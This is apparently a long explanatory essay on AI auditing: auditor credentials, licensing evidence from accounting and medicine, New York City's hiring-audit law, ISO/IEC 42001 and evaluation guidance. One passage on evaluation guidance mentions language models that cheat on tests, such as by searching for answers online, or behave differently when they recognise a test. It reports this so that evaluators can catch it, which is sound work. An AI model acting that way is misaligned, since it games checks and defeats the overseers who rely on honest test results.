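A credential offers the public more protection if its holder can lose it for bad work. ISACA's *Code of Professional Ethics* requires holders to work with due diligence, take on only what they are competent to do and disclose significant facts whose omission would distort their results. Anyone who witnesses a violation by a member can report it to ISACA, which can investigate and discipline the member. PECB imposes similar duties on its certificate holders and can suspend a certificate while it investigates serious complaints.

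AAIA holders must also keep the qualification that made them eligible to apply, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*. For some, this is a certificate from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which says it has a committee that hears cases of "professional incompetency". A holder who does a bad audit could therefore lose that certificate and, with it, the AAIA.

The procedures depend on someone noticing bad work and complaining. If an auditor passes a chatbot that omits instructions to stop taking a medication, a patient who bleeds as a result is unlikely to know there was an audit. A client who wanted a clean report has little reason to complain about getting one. None of the credentials in the table comes with inspections like those of the PCAOB, which pulls financial auditors' files without waiting for a complaint.

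### Who gets paid, and what they promise

Most issuers sell preparation as well as the exam. ISACA offers a review course, a manual, a workshop and a database of more than 200 practice questions. Hack The Box sells an annual subscription that includes both the course and the exam. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Practitioner* (2024) describes three levels of qualification, each with courses and an exam.

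PECB develops the courses for its own exam, and partner companies sell them. Candidates may study alone, but those who took a course can bring its materials and their notes into the exam, while the others may bring only the standard and a dictionary. PECB tells candidates that taking the course can significantly improve their chances. This may be true, and the people who know the syllabus best can provide good training, but PECB has an interest in an exam that rewards taking its course, even if the course is poor preparation for the job.

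Accreditation offers some protection here. ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for organisations that certify people, treats selling both training and certification as a threat to impartiality that the organisation must manage. UKAS and others have accredited PECB under this standard. ISACA's 2025 guide lists accreditation for four of its older certificates, but not for the AAIA. Accreditors check how an organisation runs its exams, but they don't measure how many faults its certificate holders catch.

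Certification providers claim more in their advertising than their exams can establish. ISACA invites auditors in a brochure to "validate your capabilities", but its candidate guide describes the pass mark as "the minimum standard of knowledge". Hack The Box writes that its certificate "separates the curious from the experts". GSDC reports a 94% pass rate among learners who used both its practice exams, but that rate reflects the practice exams and doesn't measure auditing ability.

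OffSec has better grounds for claiming that its certificate holders have shown "practical expertise", because they have at least broken into several AI systems and explained how. PECB can fairly claim that its lead auditors know audit procedure and have spent 300 hours using it. But neither company publishes a catch rate or a false alarm rate for its certificate holders alongside its exam rules. A hospital would need both figures before trusting a certificate holder with its letters.

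## Do credentials make evaluators better?

Suppose a hospital can choose between two auditors, only one of whom holds a certificate. The certified auditor might be more likely to notice a missing stop instruction for any of three reasons. Preparing for the exam may have taught them to look for omissions. The exam may have screened out candidates who could not do the work. Or the certificate may be a signal of existing ability that the hospital could not otherwise see.

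Different evidence would support each explanation. To test whether a course teaches, a researcher could enrol 50 of 100 beginners at random, then have all 100 mark the 200 summaries with 20 planted faults. The choice has to be random because people who sign up for courses are probably keener to begin with. To test screening, the researcher would need to have people who failed the exam work alongside people who passed, and compare how much each group misses. Employers seldom allow that, so studies tend to compare high scorers with people who only just passed. To test signalling, the researcher would compare certified and uncertified auditors who are already working, and check whether clients choose differently when they can see the certificate.

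Nobody appears to have published a test of whether credentials make AI auditors better. IAPP, which sells a certificate in AI governance, argues that modern professions rely on credentials "to verify expertise and standardize practices". It points to the privacy profession, where demand for qualified staff grew enormously once regulators required organisations to appoint them. This growth shows that a legal requirement creates jobs, but not that certified privacy officers did better work than uncertified ones.

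### When a certificate is a bad sign

If 100 people offer to audit medical chatbots and only 40 are competent, a hospital that picks one at random has a 40% chance of getting a competent auditor. If all 100 take a knowledge exam that passes 90% of the competent people and 50% of the others, 36 competent people and 30 others earn the certificate. About 55% of certificate holders are then competent, so the certificate helps the hospital a little. A practical exam that passes 80% of the competent people and 10% of the others would raise that share to 84%, but it would turn away eight competent people instead of four.

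These figures assume that everybody sits the exam. Experienced auditors with plenty of clients may not bother. If only ten of the 40 able people sit the knowledge exam, nine of them pass, along with the same 30 others:

| | Holders | Holders who are able | Non-holders who are able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge exam, everyone sits | 66 | 36 (55%) | 4 of 34 (12%) |
| Practical exam, everyone sits | 38 | 32 (84%) | 8 of 62 (13%) |
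| Knowledge exam, a quarter of the able sit | 39 | 9 (23%) | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Practical exam, a quarter of the able sit | 14 | 8 (57%) | 32 of 86 (37%) |

In the third row, requiring the certificate would cut a hospital's chance of hiring an able auditor from 40% to 23%. A certificate is a good sign only if a larger share of able auditors than of less able ones hold it. Half of the less able auditors get the knowledge certificate, so it becomes a bad sign once fewer than about 56% of the able ones take the exam. The practical certificate remains a good sign until fewer than one in eight able auditors take its exam.

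Competition between issuers could weaken the signal too. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warn in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that issuers with a profit motive may lower their requirements to offer training and credentials more cheaply and quickly. If a rival knowledge exam passed 90% of able candidates and 80% of the rest, only 43% of those who passed would be able, barely better than picking at random. Candidates would have good reason to choose the easier exam unless clients knew the difference. Faveri and colleagues want governments to set minimum requirements for training and credentials.

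### A fifth year for accountants

American accounting provides a fairly clean test of stricter entry requirements. Starting with Florida in 1983, states raised the education needed for a licence from 120 to 150 credit hours, which usually meant a fifth year of college. Supporters said this would attract better candidates and improve audits. States adopted the rule at different times, so Barrios (2022), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, could compare candidates in states that had it with those in states that did not yet.

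In the 2021 working-paper version, Barrios finds that the rule cut the number of people taking the accounting exam for the first time by about 15%. The rule did not clearly screen out weak candidates more than strong ones. The number who passed all four sections in one sitting fell by 10% and the number who failed all four fell by 14%, a difference that could be due to chance. Losing the weak candidates did little for the public, since people who fail the exam don't get a licence anyway. The strong candidates may have left because they had better uses for a year of their time.

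Barrios then looked for signs that the extra education had taught accountants something, using the online résumés of 17,592 accountants from 11 states and comparing those under the rule with others of the same sex who had started work in the same year. Accountants under the rule were not promoted faster and did not stay longer with an employer. They left public accounting at about the same rate as the others, and their job descriptions were no more complex. One likely reason is that candidates could fill the extra 30 hours with almost any courses. People with master's degrees did get promoted faster, which suggests that differences in ability can show up in résumés.

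Promotion is an indirect measure of audit quality, though. An auditor who never upsets a client may rise quickly, and the Price Waterhouse staff who agreed not to write to McKesson's customers had kept their client happy for years. Barrios reports that promotion and length of stay do go with better audits at state level, but nobody counted the errors that individual accountants caught. Everyone in the study also still had to pass the same exam, so the results concern the extra year and not the exam. States seem to have lost faith in that year. At least half are creating routes to the licence that need less education, some of which accept experience instead, according to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants?*

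### Licences that customers hardly notice

Research on other occupations has found little evidence that stricter licensing improves service, according to a 2015 review by the economist Morris Kleiner, published as a Brookings policy brief. The studies usually compare states that license the same occupation more or less strictly, and most do find effects on wages, employment and prices. Because they test the effect of making a licence harder to get, they don't show whether requiring one at all protects anyone.

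Uber drivers allow a more direct comparison. CLEAR's *Research*, a summary from an association of licensing regulators, describes a study of trips around New York City, where drivers needed a special licence, and neighbouring New Jersey, where they didn't. The study also covered Houston before and after the city relaxed its rules. Uber sends whichever driver is close by, so passengers could not choose the licensed ones. The researchers found no consistent evidence that licensing improved passengers' ratings or driving safety, measured with vehicle data. In Houston, drivers who joined after deregulation did just as well on both measures.

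Uber's own ratings may have served the same purpose as the licence there. Reviews seem to play a similar role when people hire builders and plumbers. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) found that customers on a large online home improvement platform responded more to a professional's reviews than to a platform-verified licence. In a separate survey, 13% of customers gave reviews as a reason for their choice and under 1% mentioned licensing, according to the Institute for Justice's *Prior Research Findings*. The institute campaigns against licensing, and some customers may not have mentioned licensing because they assumed that everyone had a licence.

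Customer reviews would work much less well for AI auditors than for plumbers. A hospital can tell other hospitals that an auditor was punctual and wrote clearly, but it usually can't tell them how many faults the auditor missed. Economists call such services credence goods, because buyers have to take their quality on trust even after the work is done. In theory, licensing can help most with these services. AI auditors therefore need a reliable signal of quality more than plumbers do, but their clients would also take longer to notice that a signal was unreliable.

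### Doctors who scored higher

The best evidence in favour of exams comes from medicine. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' scores on the American licensing exam with deaths among 150,907 patients. The patients had one of five common conditions, such as pneumonia or stroke, and 1,744 doctors treated them in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals between 2017 and 2019. After adjusting for factors including the patients' age and other illnesses, the study found that the odds of a patient dying in hospital were 6% lower for each standard deviation increase in the doctor's score (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). A doctor one standard deviation above average outscores about five colleagues in six. Roughly 27 in 1,000 patients died, so the difference amounts to one or two deaths per 1,000.

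Some of the researchers work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam. All the doctors had passed, so the results show that the scores carry some information about quality, but not that the pass mark is in the right place. Hospitals accounted for 12% of the variation in deaths, and doctors for 5%. If AI auditing is similar, a client might learn more from how an audit firm works than from its staff's certificates.

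A study of a renewal test found a similar result. The American Board of Internal Medicine compared the scores of more than 4,000 hospital doctors on its continuing assessment with the outcomes of over 260,000 hospital stays. Patients of doctors in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. The board runs the assessment, so it has an interest in the finding. The hospital stays date from the two years before the doctors began the assessment, so taking it can't have caused the difference. The result therefore supports using the assessment to identify better doctors, but it isn't evidence that the assessment improves them.

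An older and less encouraging review, *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013), found no strong support for the assumption that certified or recertified internists have better patient outcomes. Abulela and colleagues likewise found that board certification, a further qualification beyond the licence, did not significantly predict deaths once their model included exam scores and other factors. These results are compatible with the newer ones because a certificate reduces a score to a pass or a fail, which omits most of what the exam measured. Issuers of AI credentials could give clients more information at almost no cost by printing the score on the certificate.

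However, an exam has to test the work itself for a high score to be good evidence of skill. The medical exam covers the medicine that doctors go on to practise, while most AI auditing exams cover procedure and governance. The medical studies therefore give good reason to expect that an exam on judging medical summaries would predict who judges them well, but little reason to expect the same of an exam about audit plans.

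### What people in AI assurance think of certificates

The evidence on AI auditing itself is mostly opinion. Groves and colleagues held their 15 interviews between November 2024 and February 2025. They recruited from audit firms, model evaluators, standards bodies and companies that sell training or certification, and looked for people who had also worked in fields such as privacy. The named participants include the heads of ForHumanity and BABL AI, which both certify auditors, and the IAPP. They did not set out to interview hospitals or other buyers, whose reactions decide whether a credential works as a signal. Fifteen interviews can bring out the main arguments but are too few to show how common each view is.

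Nearly all the participants thought some form of certification or accreditation would be useful. Many said it would help practitioners market the quality of their services, which is an argument about signalling from people who would benefit from the signal. One described a company that went through a demanding certification at the request of a multinational consulting firm. The certification then allowed the company to deal with many of the firm's peers as well.

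Participants did not agree on who should issue certificates, and many proposed their own organisation. They agreed more widely that governments or national accreditation schemes should support the issuer, and two wanted regulators to be able to act against certified people who broke professional norms.

Experienced practitioners had less use for a certificate. One participant said that many people "in the trenches" already had the expertise and "don't need another certification". Groves and colleagues conclude that a certificate could mark its holder as a newcomer, as in the third row of the table. Medicine offers a partial precedent. Buscemi and colleagues report that few internists with lifetime certificates joined the renewal programme, and that relatively few leaders in the field recertified. Even the busiest AI auditors might sit the exam, however, if a large client or an insurer began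 asking for the certificate.

Participants also worried that certificates would go out of date as AI systems or laws change. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, for example, and a certificate in doing those audits would lose most of its value if the city repealed the law. One participant wanted a certificate general enough to remain useful after such changes but "precise enough that it actually has any meaning at all". The holder of a very general certificate, however, may feel qualified to approve a system in finance or healthcare without knowing the field.

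Groves and colleagues recommend dividing certification into modular tracks, such as technical testing, risk management and law, which practitioners could combine over a career. Privacy specialists already do something similar when they start with a general certificate and add one in healthcare. An issuer could then rewrite the testing module every year and the legal one only when the law changed. Tracks would also fit the participants' view that audits need teams, since few people know both statistics and law well.

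This seems a better plan than a single certificate, but it has practical problems. A hospital would have to know which modules to ask for. A module on medical summaries might also attract too few candidates to pay for a good exam, as happened with the American licence for software engineers. The content of the exam matters more than the number of modules. Many people who cannot spot a missing stop instruction would still pass a healthcare module made up of questions about privacy law.

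### Would strict entry keep out the best fault-finders?

The argument against strict entry requirements is that they would exclude people with unusual backgrounds, and that these people find the most surprising faults. The red-teamers Inie and colleagues interviewed included an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm, and neither job would count towards ISACA's entry requirements.

Good evidence shows that entry rules exclude people for reasons other than ability. Barrios found that the fifth-year requirement drove away strong accounting candidates as well as weak ones. Sutherland (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor*, reports that the requirement reduced entry 13% more among minority candidates than among others, and links the gap to parental income and financial aid. An expensive AI credential would probably have a similar effect.

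There is much less evidence that outsiders find the most surprising faults, since Inie and colleagues did not measure who succeeded. In the software testing experiments, several testers together found far more faults than one, but the testers were students with similar training, so the results support using more people rather than unusual ones.

Still, the argument only requires outsiders to be different from trained red-teamers, not better. Suppose a chatbot has 30 kinds of fault, and three red-teamers who took the same course find 12 each but only 14 between them. A fourth graduate of the course might add one more. An outsider who finds five kinds, three of them new, would be more useful to the team. But that outsider would come last in an exam that counts the faults each candidate finds, so even a good practical exam can reject someone worth hiring.

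The usual reply is that certification can be voluntary or have several levels, so nobody has to be shut out. Kleiner argued in material for the US Senate Judiciary Committee that certification may be fairer and more efficient than full licensing, which he called a monopoly enforced by the state. A participant in *Going pro?* suggested separate levels for newcomers and experienced people.

That reply is only partly convincing, because a voluntary certificate can become compulsory in practice. When everyone takes the practical exam in the table, only 13% of the people without the certificate can do the work. A hospital would be sensible to ignore them all, including the eight who can. The better the certificate works as a signal, the more an able person loses by not having one. Levels of certification help only if the lowest is cheap and open to people with no formal background.

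An exam can also let in people who trained elsewhere. In Abulela and colleagues' study, patients of doctors who went to medical school abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates, after the same adjustments. The foreign graduates had taken the same licensing exam. They were probably an unusually strong group, since they had also won posts in another country, but a rule that admitted only American graduates would have excluded them.

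Entry rules could also depend on how much harm a bad worker can do. A red-teamer who finds nothing wastes a few days' pay, and colleagues can check any fault the red-teamer reports by repeating it. An auditor who wrongly signs an opinion may mislead every hospital that relies on it. It therefore makes sense to set stricter entry rules for auditors than for red-teamers. A hospital could require a certified auditor for the opinion and still pay anyone who finds a new way to make the chatbot leave out a line.

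## When do standards sharpen an audit, and when do they make it rigid?

A certified auditor checking the surgery's chatbot needs something to check it against. This is often a standard, which is a published document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets out how to do something or what it must achieve. It can also be a law or official guidance. Whether such a document helps or hinders a skilled auditor depends largely on which part of the audit it prescribes.

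Groves and colleagues distinguish technical standards, which give exact specifications for a product, from safety standards, which may set a limit on risk, and process standards, which describe how people should work. For an auditor, a slightly different division is more useful:

| What the standard fixes | Example for the surgery's chatbot | What the auditor still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure | Compare every dose in the summary with the dose in the letter | How much a mismatch matters |
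| A measurement | Report the percentage of medicine changes that the summaries omit | Which letters to use, and whether the result is good enough |
| An outcome | Summaries must omit fewer than 1 in 1,000 medicine changes | How to find out |
| The existence of a process | The surgery must have a policy for checking summaries | Whether the policy is any good, if the auditor chooses to ask |

The dose-checking procedure gives consistent results but doesn't catch a missing stop instruction. The same chatbot would fail under the outcome standard if the auditor tested enough letters. An outcome standard leaves a lot of room for both skill and laziness, since one auditor might test 3,000 letters and another 30. It also covers only the outcomes somebody thought to write down.

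### A hiring test that a coin could pass

New York City's Local Law 144 mainly specifies a measurement. Since July 2023, employers who use software to screen job applicants have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check it for bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. Suppose the software puts forward 50% of the men who apply and 45% of the women. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the men's ratio is 1.00 and the women's is 0.90. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. American agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing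 the Audits*, 2025). An employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and still comply with it, though other laws against discrimination would apply.

Now suppose the software picks half the applicants at random. With plenty of applicants, about 50% of each group goes forward and every ratio is close to 1.00. The software is useless, yet it scores better than the one that reached 0.90. With few applicants, the same software can look biased. If only 20 women apply and half of the men go forward, the women's ratio will fall below 0.80 about 13% of the time by chance.

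A practitioner whom Groves and colleagues interviewed made the same complaint, that the law's measure ignores whether a system is accurate. Inaccuracy is a real problem with hiring software. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for her English. If the software inflated everyone's scores equally, its impact ratios would still be excellent.

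When software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. But employers choose their own cut-offs, and one with 1,000 applicants may interview only the top 50. Half of the men and half of the women could score above the median, for a ratio of 1.00, even if all 50 people interviewed were men.

### What employers published

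Few employers seem to have published anything at first. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices to applicants. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting these numbers, since an employer with no report may not have broken the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a person. Employers judge this themselves, and those that decide they aren't covered don't have to publish anything.

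Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in total. The audits appeared in 44 reports by 11 auditors and covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80.

The formula leaves so little to judge that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), of the auditing company Eticas, built software to help employers comply, which they describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Auditors have more discretion over the data that go into the formula. The city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the hiring software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An auditor may even choose whether to examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

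Auditors used this freedom in some odd ways. The rules allow invented test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used it. In some of these, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the ratios did not measure the software at all. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

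Missing data caused wider problems, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the software selects 45 of 100 women and half of the men, so the reported ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. Suppose also that the audit leaves out another 50 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's rate would fall to 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio to 0.60. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

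Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that stated how much was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

Even the formula produced less consistent results than one would expect. Dividing by the highest rate should never give a ratio above 1.00, but 54% of the audits reported at least one, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when finding that rate.

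Local Law 144 therefore restricted auditors where their judgement would have helped, and it lacked firm rules where those were needed. An auditor who noticed that the software rewarded people for speaking German had no required place to report it, and one who tested random numbers could still complete the required report. A better law would have banned random scores, limited missing data and required auditors to report any kind of serious fault.

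### The city's own checks

Somebody also has to check that employers and auditors follow the rules. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's first two years of enforcement and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper, the city agency in charge had examined the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible problems. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post for DCI, a consulting firm that sells such audits, Timko and Schmidt write that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and where employers had posted the results.

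The agency did not use its formal workbook for these reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. Following a fixed procedure would probably have helped in this case. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but not the one to investigate all 17 possible problems, so nobody has established how many were real.

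The agency also relied on complaints, but three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and advises companies to list the automated tools they use in hiring. But stricter enforcement of the same formula would still miss software that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

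### The littlest amount and the enormous amount

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, mostly requires an organisation to have certain processes. To be certified, it must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself, have its managers review the results, and keep improving these arrangements.

Some of the practitioners in *Going pro?* thought this too easy to satisfy. One said that an organisation could meet certain criteria with either minimal or enormous effort. This auditor added that a criterion was not much use "if I could build a Walmart between the two". At the surgery, the minimal effort might be a one-page assessment that says summaries could contain errors and staff should take care. The enormous effort might be a six-month study in which nurses trace what happens to patients after a bad summary. An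 auditor who asks only whether the surgery has assessed the chatbot's effects will pass both.

Others found the standard too vague to apply consistently, because two auditors in the same industry could interpret it differently. It is vague because it has to suit both a company whose chatbot suggests recipes and one whose chatbot summarises hospital letters, and the same depth of assessment would be excessive for the first or inadequate for the second. A good auditor can ask whether an assessment is thorough enough for its purpose, but can't cite a specific requirement in the standard if the client objects.

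Groves and colleagues also report the counterargument that even an imperfect standard gives people a shared direction and something to improve. One participant expected AI standards to develop like building codes, which eventually defined exactly what counts as triple-pane glass. Another suggested templates for common uses of AI, such as hiring, that auditors could adapt to related uses. But others feared that even a brief period under bad standards would turn audits into a symbolic exercise and damage the profession's reputation.

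Local Law 144 gives the reply some support. Because employers had to publish results, researchers could examine 116 audits, identify their faults and draw up ten recommendations for future laws. These include a central public archive and a rule against overwriting last year's audit with this year's, which some employers had done. Auditors' reports on ISO/IEC 42001 are normally confidential, so outsiders can learn much less from their faults. An imperfect standard is a much better starting point if people can see how it fails and somebody is responsible for revising it.

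### Official advice on running a test

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, mostly procedural guidance for third-party evaluators on automated tests of language models. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The guidance covers existing tests that a computer grades, often with another language model.

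Evaluators should begin by writing down why they are running the test and exactly what it should measure, including what it leaves out. They should read some of the questions themselves and check that the best models don't all get nearly full marks. If a model does the grading, they should compare its marks with people's on a representative sample. They should start with small runs, report the uncertainty in the results and keep complete records, including the model's version.

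The document's most specific advice is about choosing instructions and reporting their score using the same test items, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Suppose an evaluator tries 30 ways of telling a model to summarise letters and reports the highest score. The winning instruction probably did well partly by luck, so its score on those letters will be too high. The document therefore recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploring, 70–80% for adjusting the instructions and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result.

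With the 500 hospital letters, that might mean five for exploring, 375 for adjusting and 120 for the final test. This would give an unbiased score, but an imprecise one for rare faults. If the evaluator found no dangerous omissions in 120 letters, the true rate could still be about 1 in 40. An evaluator looking for rare omissions should save far more than 120 letters for the final test. The document allows this, since a footnote calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of items matters more. But a hurried evaluator, or a client checking compliance, may overlook the footnote and treat the percentages as a requirement.

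The guidance mostly lets evaluators make their own choices and asks them to explain them. It also warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, which is one way a test becomes rigid. To counter this, it tells them to read transcripts of the model's work, especially failures and strange answers. They should look for models that cheat, for example by searching for the answers online, or that behave differently because they recognise a test.

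Much of the surgery's problem falls outside the document, which does not cover how to design a new test, interpret results or red-team a system. It also leaves out tests that need an expert's judgement, such as deciding whether a summary is good enough for a doctor. For AI agents, it mainly refers readers to other guidance. The International Network does not say which steps an evaluator with little money should do first, or whether a cheaper version of a test still counts as good practice. Small firms would probably like answers to both, because a client who pays for three days' work will not get everything on the list.

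### Ten doublings between revisions

Any standard that describes particular tests has to be updated as models improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, defining length as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

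If a committee revises its standard every three years, the length of task a model can manage has time to double ten times between versions. A model that could manage a one-hour task when the committee published would be followed by one that could manage a 1,024-hour task, which is about six months of full-time work.

The trend may not last that long. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the newer rate at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. As of November 2026 it was still about tenfold. The post gave METR's earlier estimate as a doubling every seven months. Even at that slower rate, the one-hour task would grow about 35 times in three years, to nearly a week's work, before the next revision.

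Many parts of a three-year-old syllabus will still apply, because they don't depend on the length of tasks AI can complete, which METR measures mostly in software. However capable the chatbot is, an auditor will still need 3,000 clean letters to support a claim of fewer than 1 omission in 1,000. The rules for changing a patient's blood thinner will stay much the same, and so will the reasons for not letting a client choose the sample.

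Particular tests and lists of typical faults will age much faster. Nearly all models may soon get full marks on a test that once separated good ones from bad ones. METR had to update its own test in 2026, adding longer tasks and removing some that turned out to be flawed. Methods of checking can also become impractical. An auditor can repeat an hour of a model's work to check it, but not six months of it, so they will have to decide which parts to examine and what evidence to demand for the rest.

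Updating a syllabus every three years is therefore often enough for statistics and ethics but much too slow for the tests. Certificates that people renew every three years through further study alone have a similar problem.

### Fixed goals and changeable methods

One remedy is to keep the goal of an audit stable while letting its methods change. For the surgery, the goal might be that a summary must contain everything a doctor needs to treat the patient safely. A separate list of tests might include comparing doses and checking for instructions to stop a drug, and a committee could revise it twice a year. If a new chatbot began leaving kidney test results out of its summaries before the list mentioned them, the auditor would still have to report the omission because it would violate the goal.

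Brundage and colleagues propose something close to this for the most advanced AI developers. Auditors would all follow the same overall process and use the same report structure, but they would choose their own methods and could change the scope when they found something unexpected. They could also define their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company had picked. They would examine slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, in depth from time to time, and look again after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor what changes from day to day.

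Auditors' certificates could also expire, as Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to do. The part on sampling might last ten years, while the part on current models' faults could expire after one. To renew the second part, the auditor would take a new planted-fault test with outputs from recent models. The test would cost more than a ten-hour online course, but it would show whether the auditor could still find the faults.

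A standard could also protect time for unscripted testing. In a 100-hour audit, for example, it might reserve 20 hours for the auditor to try whatever seems promising and keep a log, as testers do in session-based test management. Without such a rule, a client who wants a cheaper audit will probably ask to cut these hours first, because the auditor can't promise to find anything in them. A minimum would also help stop paperwork from crowding out testing, as opponents of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 feared it would.

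The main objection to flexible rules is that they help clients find lenient auditors. According to Gerchick and colleagues, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies carrying out audits under Local Law 144 worried that its loose wording would let bad actors choose only favourable data. One auditor in the sample of 116 declared whether tools had "passed", sometimes when demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

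A developer can gain a lot from a lenient audit. Suppose the surgery's chatbot makes one dangerous omission per 100 letters, and every auditor spots any omission in the letters they read. An auditor who reads 300 letters has only a 5% chance of finding nothing wrong, while one who reads 50 has a 60% chance. If the developer could hire three auditors to read 50 letters each and publish only the best result, its chance of a clean report would rise to 94%. All three auditors could be honest, and all their reports might meet a standard that required only a "sufficient" sample.

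Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before taking certain roles. These measures address auditors' incentives. A standard could also set a minimum sample and require developers to disclose every audit they commission, including those they abandon. It could require auditors to file their plans before seeing any results, which the International Network's document describes as good practice in evaluation.

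Like the 1939 rule for financial auditors, a standard for AI audits can make some steps compulsory and leave others to the auditor. Firm rules make most sense for terms that a client would want to weaken, such as the sample size, the source of the letters and the hours of free testing. The auditor should still choose which faults to look for. A lenient auditor could spend the 20 free hours on easy letters, and this would come to light only if someone competent read the log.

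## Can shared incident databases keep evaluators' skill up to date?

An auditor with 20 free hours to test the surgery's chatbot has to decide what to try. If a chatbot in another town lost a kidney test last month, it would help the auditor to know, but a standards committee may take three years to add the fault to its list. An incident database, a shared and searchable collection of reports of AI failures or near misses, could spread the news within weeks. People who want a good one for AI usually point to American aviation, which has had one since 1976.

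### The same mountain twice

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, flew into Mount Weather after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. According to NASA (2021), the United crew told their airline, but there was no system for telling other airlines.

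The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, opened a reporting scheme in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union said that reports could not go to the FAA, which can suspend a pilot's licence. So the FAA agreed to pay for a new scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and NASA, which has no power over pilots, agreed to run it.

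Anyone may send in a report, but most come from people who work in aviation, such as pilots, controllers and cabin crew. A pilot might mishear an instruction, descend too far and climb back before anything happens. Under a regulation reprinted in NASA (2016), the FAA may not use the pilot's report to punish them unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake from radar instead, the pilot can still avoid a penalty by proving that they reported it within 10 days. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists further conditions, including a clean record for the previous five years. A pilot who has made an honest mistake therefore has a good reason to report it quickly.

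At least two qualified people assess each report, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an online summary of the scheme. Analysts remove anything that identifies the people involved, and NASA then shares the data with the aviation community. To get lessons back to pilots, analysts alert anyone who can correct a hazard, print instructive cases in a newsletter called CALLBACK, and conduct research, according to ASRS's *program briefing*. By September 2017 the system had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued over 6,350 alerts, or about one alert for every 234 reports (NASA, 2017). The number of reports has since passed 2 million.

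Flying has become much safer since 1976, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to ASRS. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

### A number for every flaw

Software security has a different system, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), which gives each publicly known security flaw a number. The American non-profit MITRE has run it since 1999 with government money. Someone who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker in private. The maker, or another of the several hundred organisations that can issue numbers, reserves one while the maker writes a fix. Ideally the record and the fix come out together. Many researchers publish the flaw after 90 days whether or not there is a fix, which puts pressure on slow companies.

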